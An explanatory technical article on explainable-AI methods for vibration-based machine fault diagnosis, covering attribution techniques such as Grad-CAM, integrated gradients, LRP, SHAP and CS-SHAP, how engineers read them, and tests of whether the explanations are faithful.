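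The ditching of an H160 off Brazil on 2 January 2026 shows how much work an unexplained failure can create. The helicopter was cruising at 4,500 feet with eight people on board when a joint broke at the end of a pitch rod, which sets the angle of one rotor blade. *Brazilian investigators detail failure that led to H160 ditching* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the pilots felt severe vibration and landed on the sea about 90 seconds later. Everyone escaped unhurt. In its first statement, Airbus (2026) confirmed that the rod had broken but could not say why.

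Until they knew the cause, the authorities had to treat every H160 as suspect. EASA ordered operators to replace the rod-end bearings before they reached 165 flight hours. According to FlightGlobal, by February Airbus had examined five of the removed sets and found no defects, and a separate inspection of 49 sets of pitch rods, covering 80 percent of the fleet, had found none permanently bent.

Meanwhile, the Brazilian investigators had found a fatigue fracture in a part that was bent by about 2.5 degrees. According to AIN (2026), hangar camera footage led them to believe that a pitch rod had pressed against the airframe during a rotor test on 24 December, nine days before the accident, but in February they could not yet tell whether it was the same rod. Airbus planned to withdraw the replacement order, and the FAA withdrew its own. The investigators later found that improper work on the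 rotor had caused the ditching. According to Aviation Week's *New H160 Maintenance, HUMS Algorithms After Brazil Ditching*, Airbus responded with new maintenance procedures and HUMS algorithms.

The base-rate problem also applies to new algorithms. FlightGlobal puts the fleet at 65 helicopters. If each made two flights a day and an algorithm gave a false alarm on 1 percent of them, operators would have about 475 false alarms a year, for a kind of damage that has caused one known ditching. One accident also provides very little data for estimating how often an algorithm would detect such damage. The new procedures may prevent more accidents than the algorithms, because they act on the cause before any rod is bent.

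### Do explanations improve decisions?

Experiments on explanations have had mixed results, and most used tasks that have little to do with vibration. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the experiments closest to maintenance, in which electronics factory workers made 9,600 assessments of whether products in photographs had defects. Some workers saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a heat map of the image areas behind it. Those with heat maps performed 7.7 percentage points better (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a second experiment, radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays performed 4.7 points better with heat maps.

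A factory worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a scratch. When people cannot check the explanation so easily, the benefit may disappear. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

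Showing people how a model works did not prevent this either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of simple models. People who could see a small model's workings were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

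These results do not transfer directly to a maintenance hangar, where engineers have training, time and other instruments. But they show whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which is the right thing to measure. A questionnaire that finds engineers trust a network more after seeing its heat maps measures only their trust. If 99 alarms in 100 are false, an explanation that only makes engineers more willing to accept alarms will lead to more needless inspections.

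The order in which people receive information may matter as much as its content. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for instance by having them decide for themselves before they saw its suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations, although participants liked them less. A maintenance department could similarly have an analyst examine the envelope spectrum and record a judgement before opening the network's diagnosis. This would take more of the analyst's time for each alarm, so it would be practical for a few alarms a week but probably not for 10,000.

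## Why is a heat map over a vibration signal hard to read?

A heat map over a vibration signal highlights some of the readings, each covering about 0.02 milliseconds, and an engineer cannot recognize a pit in a bearing from a single reading. The engineer may therefore learn nothing from the map even if every score in it is correct. A heat map over a photograph is easier to read because anyone can check a highlighted spot by eye.

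### How the main methods compute their scores

*SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) lists Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP among the common attribution methods. Each explains the network's output for one class on one input.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose this layer because its channels respond to the most complex patterns that still have a position in the input. Let $A^k_t$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $t$, $T$ the number of positions and $y$ the score of the class before softmax. The method calculates how strongly $y$ reacts to each channel, averages this over all positions, and adds up the channels with these averages as weights:

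$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_t},\qquad L_t=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_t\Big).$$

The maximum removes negative values, so the map contains only evidence for the class. The map also has only as many positions as the last convolutional layer. In the first section's example of three-weight kernels with repeated pooling, the eighth convolutional layer has only 23 positions, 2.7 milliseconds apart, for a window of 3,000 readings. An engineer might make out bursts every 9.3 milliseconds on this map, but not the ringing inside them.

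Integrated gradients give a score to every reading. The obvious approach is to take the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a reading changes slightly, but this fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $F(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x=2$ is zero. Their method starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

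$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. The calculation usually takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

The baseline should be an input without evidence for any class, and for photographs a black image works well. The vibration equivalent is a signal of zeros, which corresponds to a machine standing still. A network trained on windows scaled to lie between −1 and 1 has never received such a signal, so its output for it may not be neutral. If the baseline were a healthy recording instead, the scores would also depend on the shaft's position when that recording started.

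LRP goes backwards through the network and divides the output among the units of each layer. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes it to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_k\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k,$$

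where $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight between the two. If a unit with relevance 1 received contributions of 6 and −2, they get 1.5 and −0.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the scores become huge, so users need a modified rule. Several rules satisfy the same conditions, and they give different maps.

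SHAP applies an idea from game theory for sharing a joint profit among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as the players. Let $f(S)$ be the average output when the parts in the set $S$ have their real values and the others vary as they do in other data. The score of part $i$ out of $M$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

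Suppose an input has two parts, and the output is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The first part adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.45. The second part's score is 0.25, and the two scores add up to the total rise of 0.7. A window of 1,024 readings has more than $10^{308}$ subsets, so programs sample some of them or group readings together. Most programs also replace absent readings as if readings were independent, which produces signals with jumps that no machine would make.

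Attribution methods can give different results even when calculated exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, whereas the Shapley calculation splits it equally. The credits add up to 1 in both cases, and the choice between the methods depends on how one defines a contribution.

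### An example with two tones

A small example shows what happens to a perfectly correct map of raw readings. Let a window of 0.1 seconds contain two tones,

$$x(t)=\cos(2\pi\cdot100\,t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot160\,t),$$

and let the network's output be the squared strength of the 100 Hz tone, which here is 1. The 160 Hz tone has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients with a silent baseline then give the reading at time $t$, one of $N$ readings, the score

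$$\frac{2}{N}\,x(t)\cos(2\pi\cdot100\,t)=\frac1N\big[1+\cos(2\pi\cdot200\,t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot60\,t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot260\,t)\big].$$

The network uses only the 100 Hz frequency, but the heat map has ripples at 60, 200 and 260 Hz and none at 100 Hz. The ripples at 60 and 260 Hz come from the tone that the network ignores.

If the window starts 5 milliseconds later, the output is still exactly 1, but nearly every reading has a new value and a new score. The first reading scored four times the average before the shift and 1.4 times the average after it. A scratch in a photograph is still recognisable after it moves a few pixels, but an engineer comparing these two maps would have to work out that they describe the same diagnosis.

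Heat maps are harder to read for bearing faults, because the evidence is how often bursts of ringing recur, which no single reading or burst can show. Decker and colleagues plotted heat-map scores from two methods over the raw signal for a CNN that had correctly identified an outer-race fault. They found it hardly possible to infer any concrete reason for the diagnosis from the plots.

### Moving the explanation to another domain

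Engineers transform a vibration signal before reading it, and researchers have tried to put the heat map's scores on the same axes that engineers use. The choice of axes affects where the evidence appears. The table shows this for an idealised outer-race fault in the CWRU bearing, with 3,000 Hz ringing that swells and fades 107 times a second.

| What the scores cover | Where the evidence appears | What an engineer cannot read from the map |
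|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | In bursts every 9.3 ms | Any frequency, without further calculation |
| Spectrum | 2,893, 3,000 and 3,107 Hz | The blow rate, except as a gap between peaks |
| Time-frequency picture | Patches near 3,000 Hz every 9.3 ms | The blow rate as a number |
| Envelope spectrum | 107 Hz | The resonance |
| Envelope spectrum in multiples of shaft speed | 3.585 | The resonance |
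| Carrier and modulation frequency | The point 3,000 Hz, 107 Hz | The moment of each burst |

The simplest way to make the map readable is to turn the signal into an image before training. Mey and Neufeld (2022), in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, trained CNNs on images with shaft speed on one axis and either frequency or order on the other. An order is a frequency divided by the shaft speed. When a shaft slows from 1,797 to 900 revolutions per minute, a resonance stays at 3,000 Hz but moves from order 100 to order 200. The outer-race peak moves from 107 to 54 Hz but stays at order 3.585. An engineer can therefore tell from the shape of a highlighted line whether it comes from a structural resonance or from a source whose frequency follows shaft speed. They applied Grad-CAM, LRP and a modified version of LIME, which switches parts of the input off and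 fits a simple linear model to the effect on the output. According to the survey *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), all three methods highlighted features specific to each class fairly successfully.

A network trained on time-frequency pictures can learn only from what they retain, and they usually leave out the phase, the position of each oscillation within its cycle. Their resolution is also fixed. With analysis frames of 5 milliseconds, the blows appear separately, but the frequency bands are about 200 Hz wide. With frames of 50 milliseconds, the bands are 20 Hz wide, but the blows run together. A heat map over such a picture explains only a network trained on these pictures, so it doesn't help an operator who already has one trained on raw signals.

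Some researchers go further and train on a few statistics calculated by hand. According to the maritime survey, Brusa and colleagues applied SHAP to two older kinds of classifier for bearings. The most important features were skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of readings is, and the shape factor. This explanation is short, but skewness is not tied to either ring of the bearing, so an engineer cannot use it to check where the damage is.

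### Carrying the scores through a Fourier transform

It is possible to keep the network and its raw input and still get scores for frequencies. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, place two extra steps in front of a trained network. One transforms the signal into its frequencies and the other transforms it back, so the network receives the same input as before. The attribution method then goes one step further back and stops at the frequencies. If component $k$ has strength $r_k$ and phase $\varphi_k$, and reading $x_n$ has the score $R_n$, the score of the component is

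$$R_k=r_k\sum_n\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi kn}{N}-\varphi_k\Big)\frac{R_n}{x_n}.$$

In the two-tone example, this formula gives the 100 Hz tone a score of 1 and the 160 Hz tone a score of 0, which exactly matches how the network works. Vielhaben and colleagues give an example of a network that classifies speakers by sex from real recordings. The scores over time were spread fairly evenly over the loud parts of the recording, but the scores over frequency showed that the network relied on a fundamental tone between 180 and 200 Hz and its multiples, which is typical of female voices.

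A plain Fourier transform is less useful for a bearing, because it puts the scores at the resonance. Decker and colleagues therefore used the envelope spectrum. Besides the envelope $e(t)$, the Hilbert transform gives a phase $\theta(t)$, with $x(t)=e(t)\cos\theta(t)$. If $z$ is the spectrum of the envelope, the signal can be rebuilt from $z$ and $\theta$, and the trained network $f$ becomes a function of the envelope spectrum:

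$$\tilde f(z)=f\big(\mathcal F^{-1}(z)\cos\theta\big),$$

where $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform. With $\theta$ held fixed this only adds one linear layer at the front, so any attribution method for neural networks works on it without retraining.

They then measured how much of the total score fell within 2 percent of the ball-pass frequency of the outer race or ten of its multiples. By this measure, as described earlier, the CNN relied on the fault frequency more than the other two networks did. They also tested the networks at 900 revolutions per minute after training them at 1,500. The CNN found only 58 percent of the faults but raised almost no false alarms. Less than half of the fully connected network's alarms were correct, on data where 45 percent of the signals were faulty. The network with the worst result also relied least on the fault frequencies. This agreement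 is encouraging, but with only three networks it could easily be chance.

Such shares should be compared with a baseline. The outer-race frequency of the Paderborn bearings is 3.05 times the shaft speed, or 76 Hz at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The eleven permitted bands together cover about 200 Hz, so if a map's scores were spread evenly below 855 Hz, nearly a quarter of them would still fall inside the bands.

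Holding the phase fixed causes a more serious problem. The phase contains the frequency of the ringing, so the resonance can never receive a score. Integrated gradients still distribute the whole difference in output, so all of it goes to the envelope frequencies. If a network recognised a bearing by the resonance of its housing, the map would wrongly attribute the output to the envelope.

### Carrier and modulation together: CS-SHAP

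In an artificial example, two classes of fault excite the same two resonances. In one class, the ringing at 3,000 Hz recurs 107 times a second and the ringing at 4,000 Hz recurs 162 times. In the other class, the rates are swapped. Both classes have both resonances in the spectrum and both rates in the envelope spectrum. They differ in which rate goes with which resonance, and a spectrum shows this only if it is fine enough to separate the side peaks.

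*CS-SHAP* (2025) puts the scores on a map that has an axis for each. The carrier frequency is the frequency of the ringing, and the modulation frequency is the rate at which the ringing swells and fades. In simplified form, the cyclic-spectral transform first divides the signal into frequency bands, follows the strength $|X(t,f_c)|$ of each band over time, and then takes the Fourier transform of that strength:

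$$Z(f_c,f_m)=\sum_t |X(t,f_c)|\,e^{-2\pi i f_m t}.$$

An outer-race fault appears on the map as a point at a carrier frequency of 3,000 Hz and a modulation frequency of 107 Hz. The method places the inverse transform in front of the trained network, as with the Fourier transform above, and computes SHAP values for the points on the map. The network's weights do not change, and it still takes raw signals as input.

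The resolution suits bearings quite well. The frames that separate the bands must be shorter than 9.3 milliseconds to follow 107 swells a second, so the carrier bands are at least about 107 Hz wide, which is narrow enough to locate a resonance. The resolution along the modulation axis depends on the length of the whole window, and is about 12 Hz for the 85-millisecond windows discussed earlier.

*CS-SHAP* tests the method on simulated signals, CWRU bearing recordings and a gearbox, and compares its maps with those of Grad-CAM and of SHAP values over time, frequency, the envelope spectrum and time-frequency pictures. The paper concludes that the carrier-modulation maps are clearer and closer to the physics of the faults. The simulated signals are the strongest evidence for this, because the researchers chose which combinations of carrier and modulation distinguish the classes and so knew what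 the maps should show. The real recordings are a weaker test, because their maps are compared with what an engineer expects to find.

The method needs a lot of computation, because SHAP already needs many runs of the network and a map with two axes has many points. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, which followed two months later, groups neighbouring points into patches. Instead of enumerating all sets, it uses a number of runs that grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Patches make the map less detailed, though. A patch that covered 60 Hz of the modulation axis could include both 107 Hz and 162 Hz, and the map would no longer show which ring was damaged.

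Scaling by shaft speed puts the same fault in the same place at every speed, but the network or the explanation needs a correct speed measurement for each recording. The CNN in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (Lu, Bray and colleagues, 2023) takes an envelope spectrum from order 0 to 30 as its input. A Grad-CAM peak at order 3.05 is easy to read largely because the preprocessing has already extracted the envelope. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the cutoff at order 30 also removes everything in the envelope spectrum above 750 Hz.

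### Asking about a concept

An engineer might prefer to ask directly whether the network responds to a particular feature, such as ringing that recurs at the outer-race frequency. In 2023, Decker and colleagues were among the first to try this on vibration signals, in the paper that supplied the impulse model at the start. They adapted testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method from image recognition that had been used to check, for example, whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

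They simulated 200 signals with bursts at the outer-race frequency and 200 with bursts at random rates, varying the resonance, decay and noise in both groups. They ran these through the trained network and recorded the outputs of the layer before last. A linear classifier then looked for a boundary between the two groups. The vector $v$ perpendicular to this boundary points towards "modulated at the outer-race frequency". For each real recording, they calculated whether a small step along $v$ would raise the score $y$ of the fault class. The result is the share of the recordings $X$ for which it would:

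$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X:\ \nabla y(x)\cdot v>0\}|}{|X|}.$$

This method requires a linear boundary between the groups. Only two of the five trained architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, separated the groups reliably. The other three were just as accurate on CWRU data, so a network can classify these recordings well without representing the fault rate in a form this method can find.

On CWRU data, DenseNet had higher scores than ResNet, although their accuracies were nearly identical. On Paderborn data from artificially damaged bearings, the scores were mostly around or well below 50 percent, so most predictions did not respond positively to the concept. The clearest finding came from bearings with real wear, where DenseNet's score was about 80 percent for outer-race faults and much lower for inner-race faults. It recognised 89 percent of the outer-race faults but only 60 percent of the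 inner-race faults.

The answer is a single percentage in terms an engineer already uses, but it applies to a class of recordings, so it cannot justify one alarm. It also counts only the direction of each effect, so a tiny response counts as much as a large one. Someone also has to think of the concept beforehand, which rules out unknown quirks of the test rig. More recent methods, such as CENDRe (Holzapfel and colleagues, 2026), avoid this last problem by searching for concepts automatically, but the engineer then has to work out what each concept means, and a peak at 2,000 Hz can be hard to name.

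### Showing similar cases

Vielhaben and colleagues cite a comparison of explanation methods in which users preferred similar training examples to heat maps for time series. Lu and colleagues built an example-based explanation for bearings. They stored a Grad-CAM map of every training recording in a library. For a new recording, the program returns the few library entries of the predicted class whose maps are most similar. One version compares the whole map, and the other compares only the bands around the fault frequency and its next two multiples.

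They used six Paderborn bearings: two healthy, two with outer-race wear and two with inner-race wear. To test whether the retrieved cases matter, they removed the training recordings that were closest on average to the test data and retrained the network.

| Training data removed | Chosen at random | Closest by whole map | Closest by fault bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
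| 40% | 98.9% | 93.4% | 92.8% |

The similar cases carry more information than random ones, though the effect is visible only after a large cut. For one inner-race recording, comparing whole maps returned cases in which the network had given little weight to the inner-race frequency, even though it had given that frequency high weight in the recording itself. Comparing only the fault bands returned more convincing cases, partly because the researchers had specified which frequencies to compare.

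There are two reasons to be careful with such cases. The program searches only the predicted class, so even a wrong diagnosis comes with several supporting examples. Lu and colleagues also cut the recordings into short pieces and put 80 percent into training. With two bearings per fault, the most similar case will often be another piece of the same recording, which shows an engineer little more than that the same machine was vibrating similarly a moment earlier. A library organised by bearing, with the closest cases from every class, would be more informative. *CS-SHAP* cites later work from 2024 in which the network itself classifies a signal by comparing it with prototypes, which are learned typical examples.

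### Who can read the result

Even a good heat map is hard to read without knowing what should be on it. In *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025), experts identify faults by comparing time-frequency maps between conditions. Timing is meaningful in a circuit breaker, so an extra patch at 200 milliseconds can point to an additional event in the mechanism. A bearing has no comparable sequence of events at fixed times. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues object that an attribution map has no theoretical value to compare it with, so an expert has to judge it by eye. Scores on an envelope spectrum partly answer this objection because an engineer can calculate where the peak should be, but only if they know the bearing and its speed.

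*LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) makes the same point about SHAP and LIME plots in factories. The plots suit model developers, but a workshop may lack the expertise to decide from them whether to replace a tool. The paper uses a language model to convert the scores into advice, which introduces a new source of error. When Chen, Liu and colleagues had a language model write maintenance reports from a fixed record of a network's outputs, 10 to 12 percent of the reports contained unsupported claims despite detailed instructions against them. Additional training lowered this to 2 percent.

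## How can one tell whether an explanation describes what the network did?

An engineer who receives a readable heat map with a peak at 107 Hz still has to find out whether the network used that peak. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to an expert and faithful if it describes what the model used, and it can be either one without the other.

Suppose a network recognises outer-race damage only by how strongly the housing rings. A map over the envelope spectrum cannot attribute the decision to the resonance, as described earlier, so it may well peak at 107 Hz. The engineer would approve of this map even though it misrepresents what the network did. If another network relies on mains hum, a faithful map will peak at 50 Hz, and the engineer may blame the attribution method when the problem is in the network.

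An expert's approval does not show that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network did. In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026) discuss scores for physical consistency, such as the share of an explanation map that falls within known fault-frequency bands. They warn that agreement with the physics does not show that a map is faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the signal or the network and check whether the map predicted the effect.

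### Removing the highlighted part

If a map correctly shows which part of the signal matters, removing that part should change the output a lot, and removing the rest should change it little. For example, a hypothetical network gives a recording a score of 0.94 for outer-race damage. The recording has 12,000 readings a second, so its spectrum ends at 6,000 Hz, and the tester divides it into five equal bands. Two attribution methods have each divided their scores among the bands. The tester then removes one band at a time, rerunning the network each time.

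| Band | Share in map A | Share in map B | Score without the band | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,200 Hz | 8% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 1,200–2,400 Hz | 12% | 25% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 2,400–3,600 Hz | 55% | 15% | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 3,600–4,800 Hz | 20% | 10% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 4,800–6,000 Hz | 5% | 5% | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns the comparison into one number. The tester ranks the $n$ bands by their share in the map and again by their drop, and takes the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each band:

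$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Map A only swaps the second and third places, so $\sum d^2=2$ and $\rho=0.9$. For map B the sum is 14 and $\rho=0.3$. Map A therefore describes this network better, although someone who expects to find 107 Hz in the lowest band might prefer map B.

A single recording is weak evidence. Of the 120 possible orders of five bands, 27 would give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a random map would reach that level more than a fifth of the time. Repeating the test on many recordings makes it informative.

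### How removal can mislead

A network's output is meaningful only for signals somewhat like those it was trained on, and removing readings can produce very different signals. For example, setting 26 readings in the middle of a burst to zero makes the signal jump at both edges of the gap. A jump contains energy at all frequencies, so the network may respond to it as it would to a blow. In that case, the score changes because of the jumps, regardless of which readings the map highlighted.

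Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, give an example in which two replacements took the probability of the predicted class from 1 to 0, whether the test started with the most or the least relevant part. Removing only the most relevant parts would have made the map look excellent. The remedy is to run the test in both orders. In the example above, removing the two bands that map A ranks lowest should leave the score near 0.9. If it fell to 0.2, the test would give no information about the map.

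Šimić and colleagues build a score from the gap between the two curves, giving extra weight to the first steps. The score is the harmonic mean of the average gap and a measure of consistency, which is the share of recordings with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one. For example, a gap of 0.3 and a consistency of 0.9 give 0.45. They applied the score on five datasets to 12 attribution methods, one of which assigned random scores, and to 23 ways of replacing the removed readings.

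On recordings of working engines, feature ablation scored highest for a deep CNN, at 0.45. Grad-CAM scored 0.31 and integrated gradients 0.22. SHAP and LIME, with the software library's default settings, scored 0.005 and 0, below the 0.009 for random scores. Feature ablation replaces parts of the input and records the change in output, much as the test does, which probably helps its score.

No single way of replacing parts of the signal was best everywhere. Zeros, the signal's average, and a filter that sharpens differences between neighbouring readings did well overall. But on the same heart recordings, one kind of CNN gave the clearest results with zeros and another with a copy of the neighbouring stretch. Šimić and colleagues therefore recommend using several replacements, and they give less weight to those that fail to separate relevant from irrelevant parts.

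Removal tests can also understate the importance of part of a signal, because vibration repeats. A network that measures the interval between bursts may need only two or three of the six or seven in a 62.5-millisecond window. Blanking any single burst then leaves the score unchanged, so the test ranks every burst as irrelevant.

### Randomising the weights

Another test is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and compute the map again for the same recording. If the map looks much the same as before, it cannot depend on anything the network learned.

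With vibration signals, an explanation can easily look right without describing what the network did. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline multiplies each reading by an average gradient, so readings near zero receive scores near zero, whatever the network's weights are. In a clear recording of an outer-race fault, the quiet stretches between impacts would stay dark on the map even for an untrained network, and the bright stretches would recur every 9.3 milliseconds. An engineer could measure that interval, calculate 107 Hz and conclude that the network had found the fault.

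Šimić and colleagues checked their score on an untrained network, whose output should not favour any part of the signal. No combination of attribution method and replacement scored above 0.006, compared with 0.45 for the trained network. This supports the score, but it does not show that each method's maps change when the weights do. Even a method that passes the randomisation test may misrepresent how a trained network works, because the test only rules out maps that ignore the weights.

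### Signals with a known answer

Nobody can tell by looking at a vibration signal what an attribution map should highlight, so researchers make artificial signals in which they control the difference between the classes. Mey and Neufeld did this in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection*, one of the first comparisons of attribution methods on vibration data.

The artificial signals contain a sine wave whose frequency rises steadily, like the vibration of a machine that is speeding up, and two tones at constant, higher frequencies. Both classes contain the constant tones, but in one class the sine wave is clipped at ±0.7. Clipping a sine wave of amplitude 1 this way reduces the amplitude at its original frequency to about 0.81 and adds a component of about 0.11 at three times that frequency, along with weaker ones at higher multiples. A good map should highlight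 these multiples but not the two constant tones.

The second dataset comes from a motor-driven shaft to which experimenters attached imbalances of several strengths. They gradually raised the speed twice per recording and made separate recordings for training and testing. Mey and Neufeld trained CNNs with two convolutional blocks on both datasets, using either frequency spectra or order spectra as input. All the networks classified the artificial signals without error. On the imbalance data, accuracy was 99.66 percent with frequency spectra and 98.49 percent with order spectra.

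When a network's scores are extremely close to 0 or 1, its gradients vanish and the Grad-CAM map is empty, so Mey and Neufeld trained towards target scores of 0.05 and 0.95 instead. They also adapted LIME to replace a whole frequency band with the same band from recordings of the other class, which keeps the altered spectra closer to real ones than filling the band with zeros would. The LIME results depended heavily on the number of bands, so they averaged over several choices.

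| Method | Artificial signals | Imbalance, by frequency | Imbalance, by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Highlighted the multiples and ignored the constant tones, but also highlighted uninformative regions for unclipped signals | Highlighted lines that follow the shaft speed | Little contrast |
| LRP | Highlighted the multiples, but also the constant tones | Mostly highlighted resonances at constant frequency, in both classes | Clearly highlighted orders 1 and 2 |
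| Adapted LIME | Highlighted a broad band above the rising sine and ignored the constant tones | Highlighted the range below 500 Hz and around 2,000 Hz | Highlighted mostly orders below 10, and bands near 14, 17 and 24 |

Mey and Neufeld also measured how much of each map for the artificial signals fell on parts of the spectrum that differ between the classes. LRP and the adapted LIME covered more of these parts than Grad-CAM did. LRP also marked many irrelevant parts, while the other two marked almost none. This is consistent with LRP's basic rule, which tends to give strong components large scores. Mey and Neufeld conclude that each method succeeded only in part. The adapted LIME also explains a whole class at once, so it cannot justify a single alarm.

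Even here the answer is uncertain, because clipping both creates the multiples and weakens the main component, and a network could separate the classes by either. Šimić and colleagues object to this kind of test because a network may need only some of the planted differences, in which case a method that reports only those is right. Mey and Neufeld assumed that their networks, which were 100 percent accurate, had captured the whole difference, but that accuracy does not show which part the networks used.

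For the imbalance data, nobody knows which features the networks used. Imbalance appears at order 1, so the maps should highlight it, but all three methods marked much more. The methods may have spread their scores too widely, or the networks may have used the other orders. LRP pointed to resonances in one representation and to orders 1 and 2 in the other, but each representation had its own network, so this difference could also come from the networks. Removing parts of the input and measuring accuracy again could help to decide. Mey and Neufeld note that it remained to be seen whether the networks would stay accurate without the parts that LIME had marked as irrelevant.

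### A frequency-band test on machine sounds

In January 2026, Buck, Cosma and colleagues ran such a test on sound instead of vibration, in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*. They used recordings of 14 types of machine, including bearings, gearboxes, fans and toy trains, sampled 16,000 times a second. Their convolutional network learned only from normal recordings. It detects anomalies by measuring how far a new recording lies from the normal ones, but it does not name the fault.

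They divided each spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero and recorded the change in the anomaly score. They then calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the relevance that four attribution methods had assigned to the bands. The four methods included occlusion, which blanks small patches of the input and records how the output changes, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

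| Method | All machines | Bearing | Gearbox | Range over the 14 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.595 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.054 | 0.418 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.424 | 0.518 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.311 | 0.332 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

The test favored occlusion, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge, because both blank parts of the spectrogram. The Grad-CAM result is more useful. Its maps matched the network well for a toy car but not at all for the bearing, so an average over machines is a poor guide to how far to trust Grad-CAM on a particular machine.

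The paper's description of the removal step is ambiguous. One passage describes retraining the model without each band, while another describes only comparing the model's outputs for the full and altered spectrograms. The difference matters because a retrained network may find other evidence, and the drop in performance would then belong to a different network from the one the maps explain. Removing a band also sometimes helped. Without the highest band, average AUROC rose from 73.5 to 76.8 percent on the development machines but fell from 72 to 69 percent on the evaluation machines.

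The ranking is different for electrocardiograms. *Signal or noise?* tested 12 attribution methods on 90 CNNs that classify electrocardiograms, also by removing the parts of the input that each method highlighted. Removing the parts SmoothGrad highlighted lowered performance the most. With 30 percent of the input removed, the AUROC was about 0.50 for SmoothGrad and 0.92 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which came last on machine sounds, was thus among the best on heartbeats. Heartbeats repeat, as blows in a bearing do, and Grad-CAM marks long continuous stretches, so removing them may have left other beats intact for the network to use.

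For bearing faults, bands of 1,600 Hz are also too wide. The characteristic fault frequencies of the CWRU bearing all lie in the lowest band, so a map that marked 107 Hz instead of 162 Hz would still pass the test. Removing the band around the resonance removes both the strength of the ringing and the rate at which it recurs, so it cannot show which of them the network used.

A more specific test would change only the timing of the ringing and keep its strength the same. The tester could rebuild an outer-race recording so that the bursts recur 125 times a second, a rate that matches no fault in this bearing at this speed. The score for outer-race damage should fall if the network measures how often the blows occur, and stay the same if the network measures the strength of the ringing. The altered signal would still consist of bursts, so it would resemble the training data more closely than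 a signal with a frequency band removed.

### Scores for interpretability in fault diagnosis

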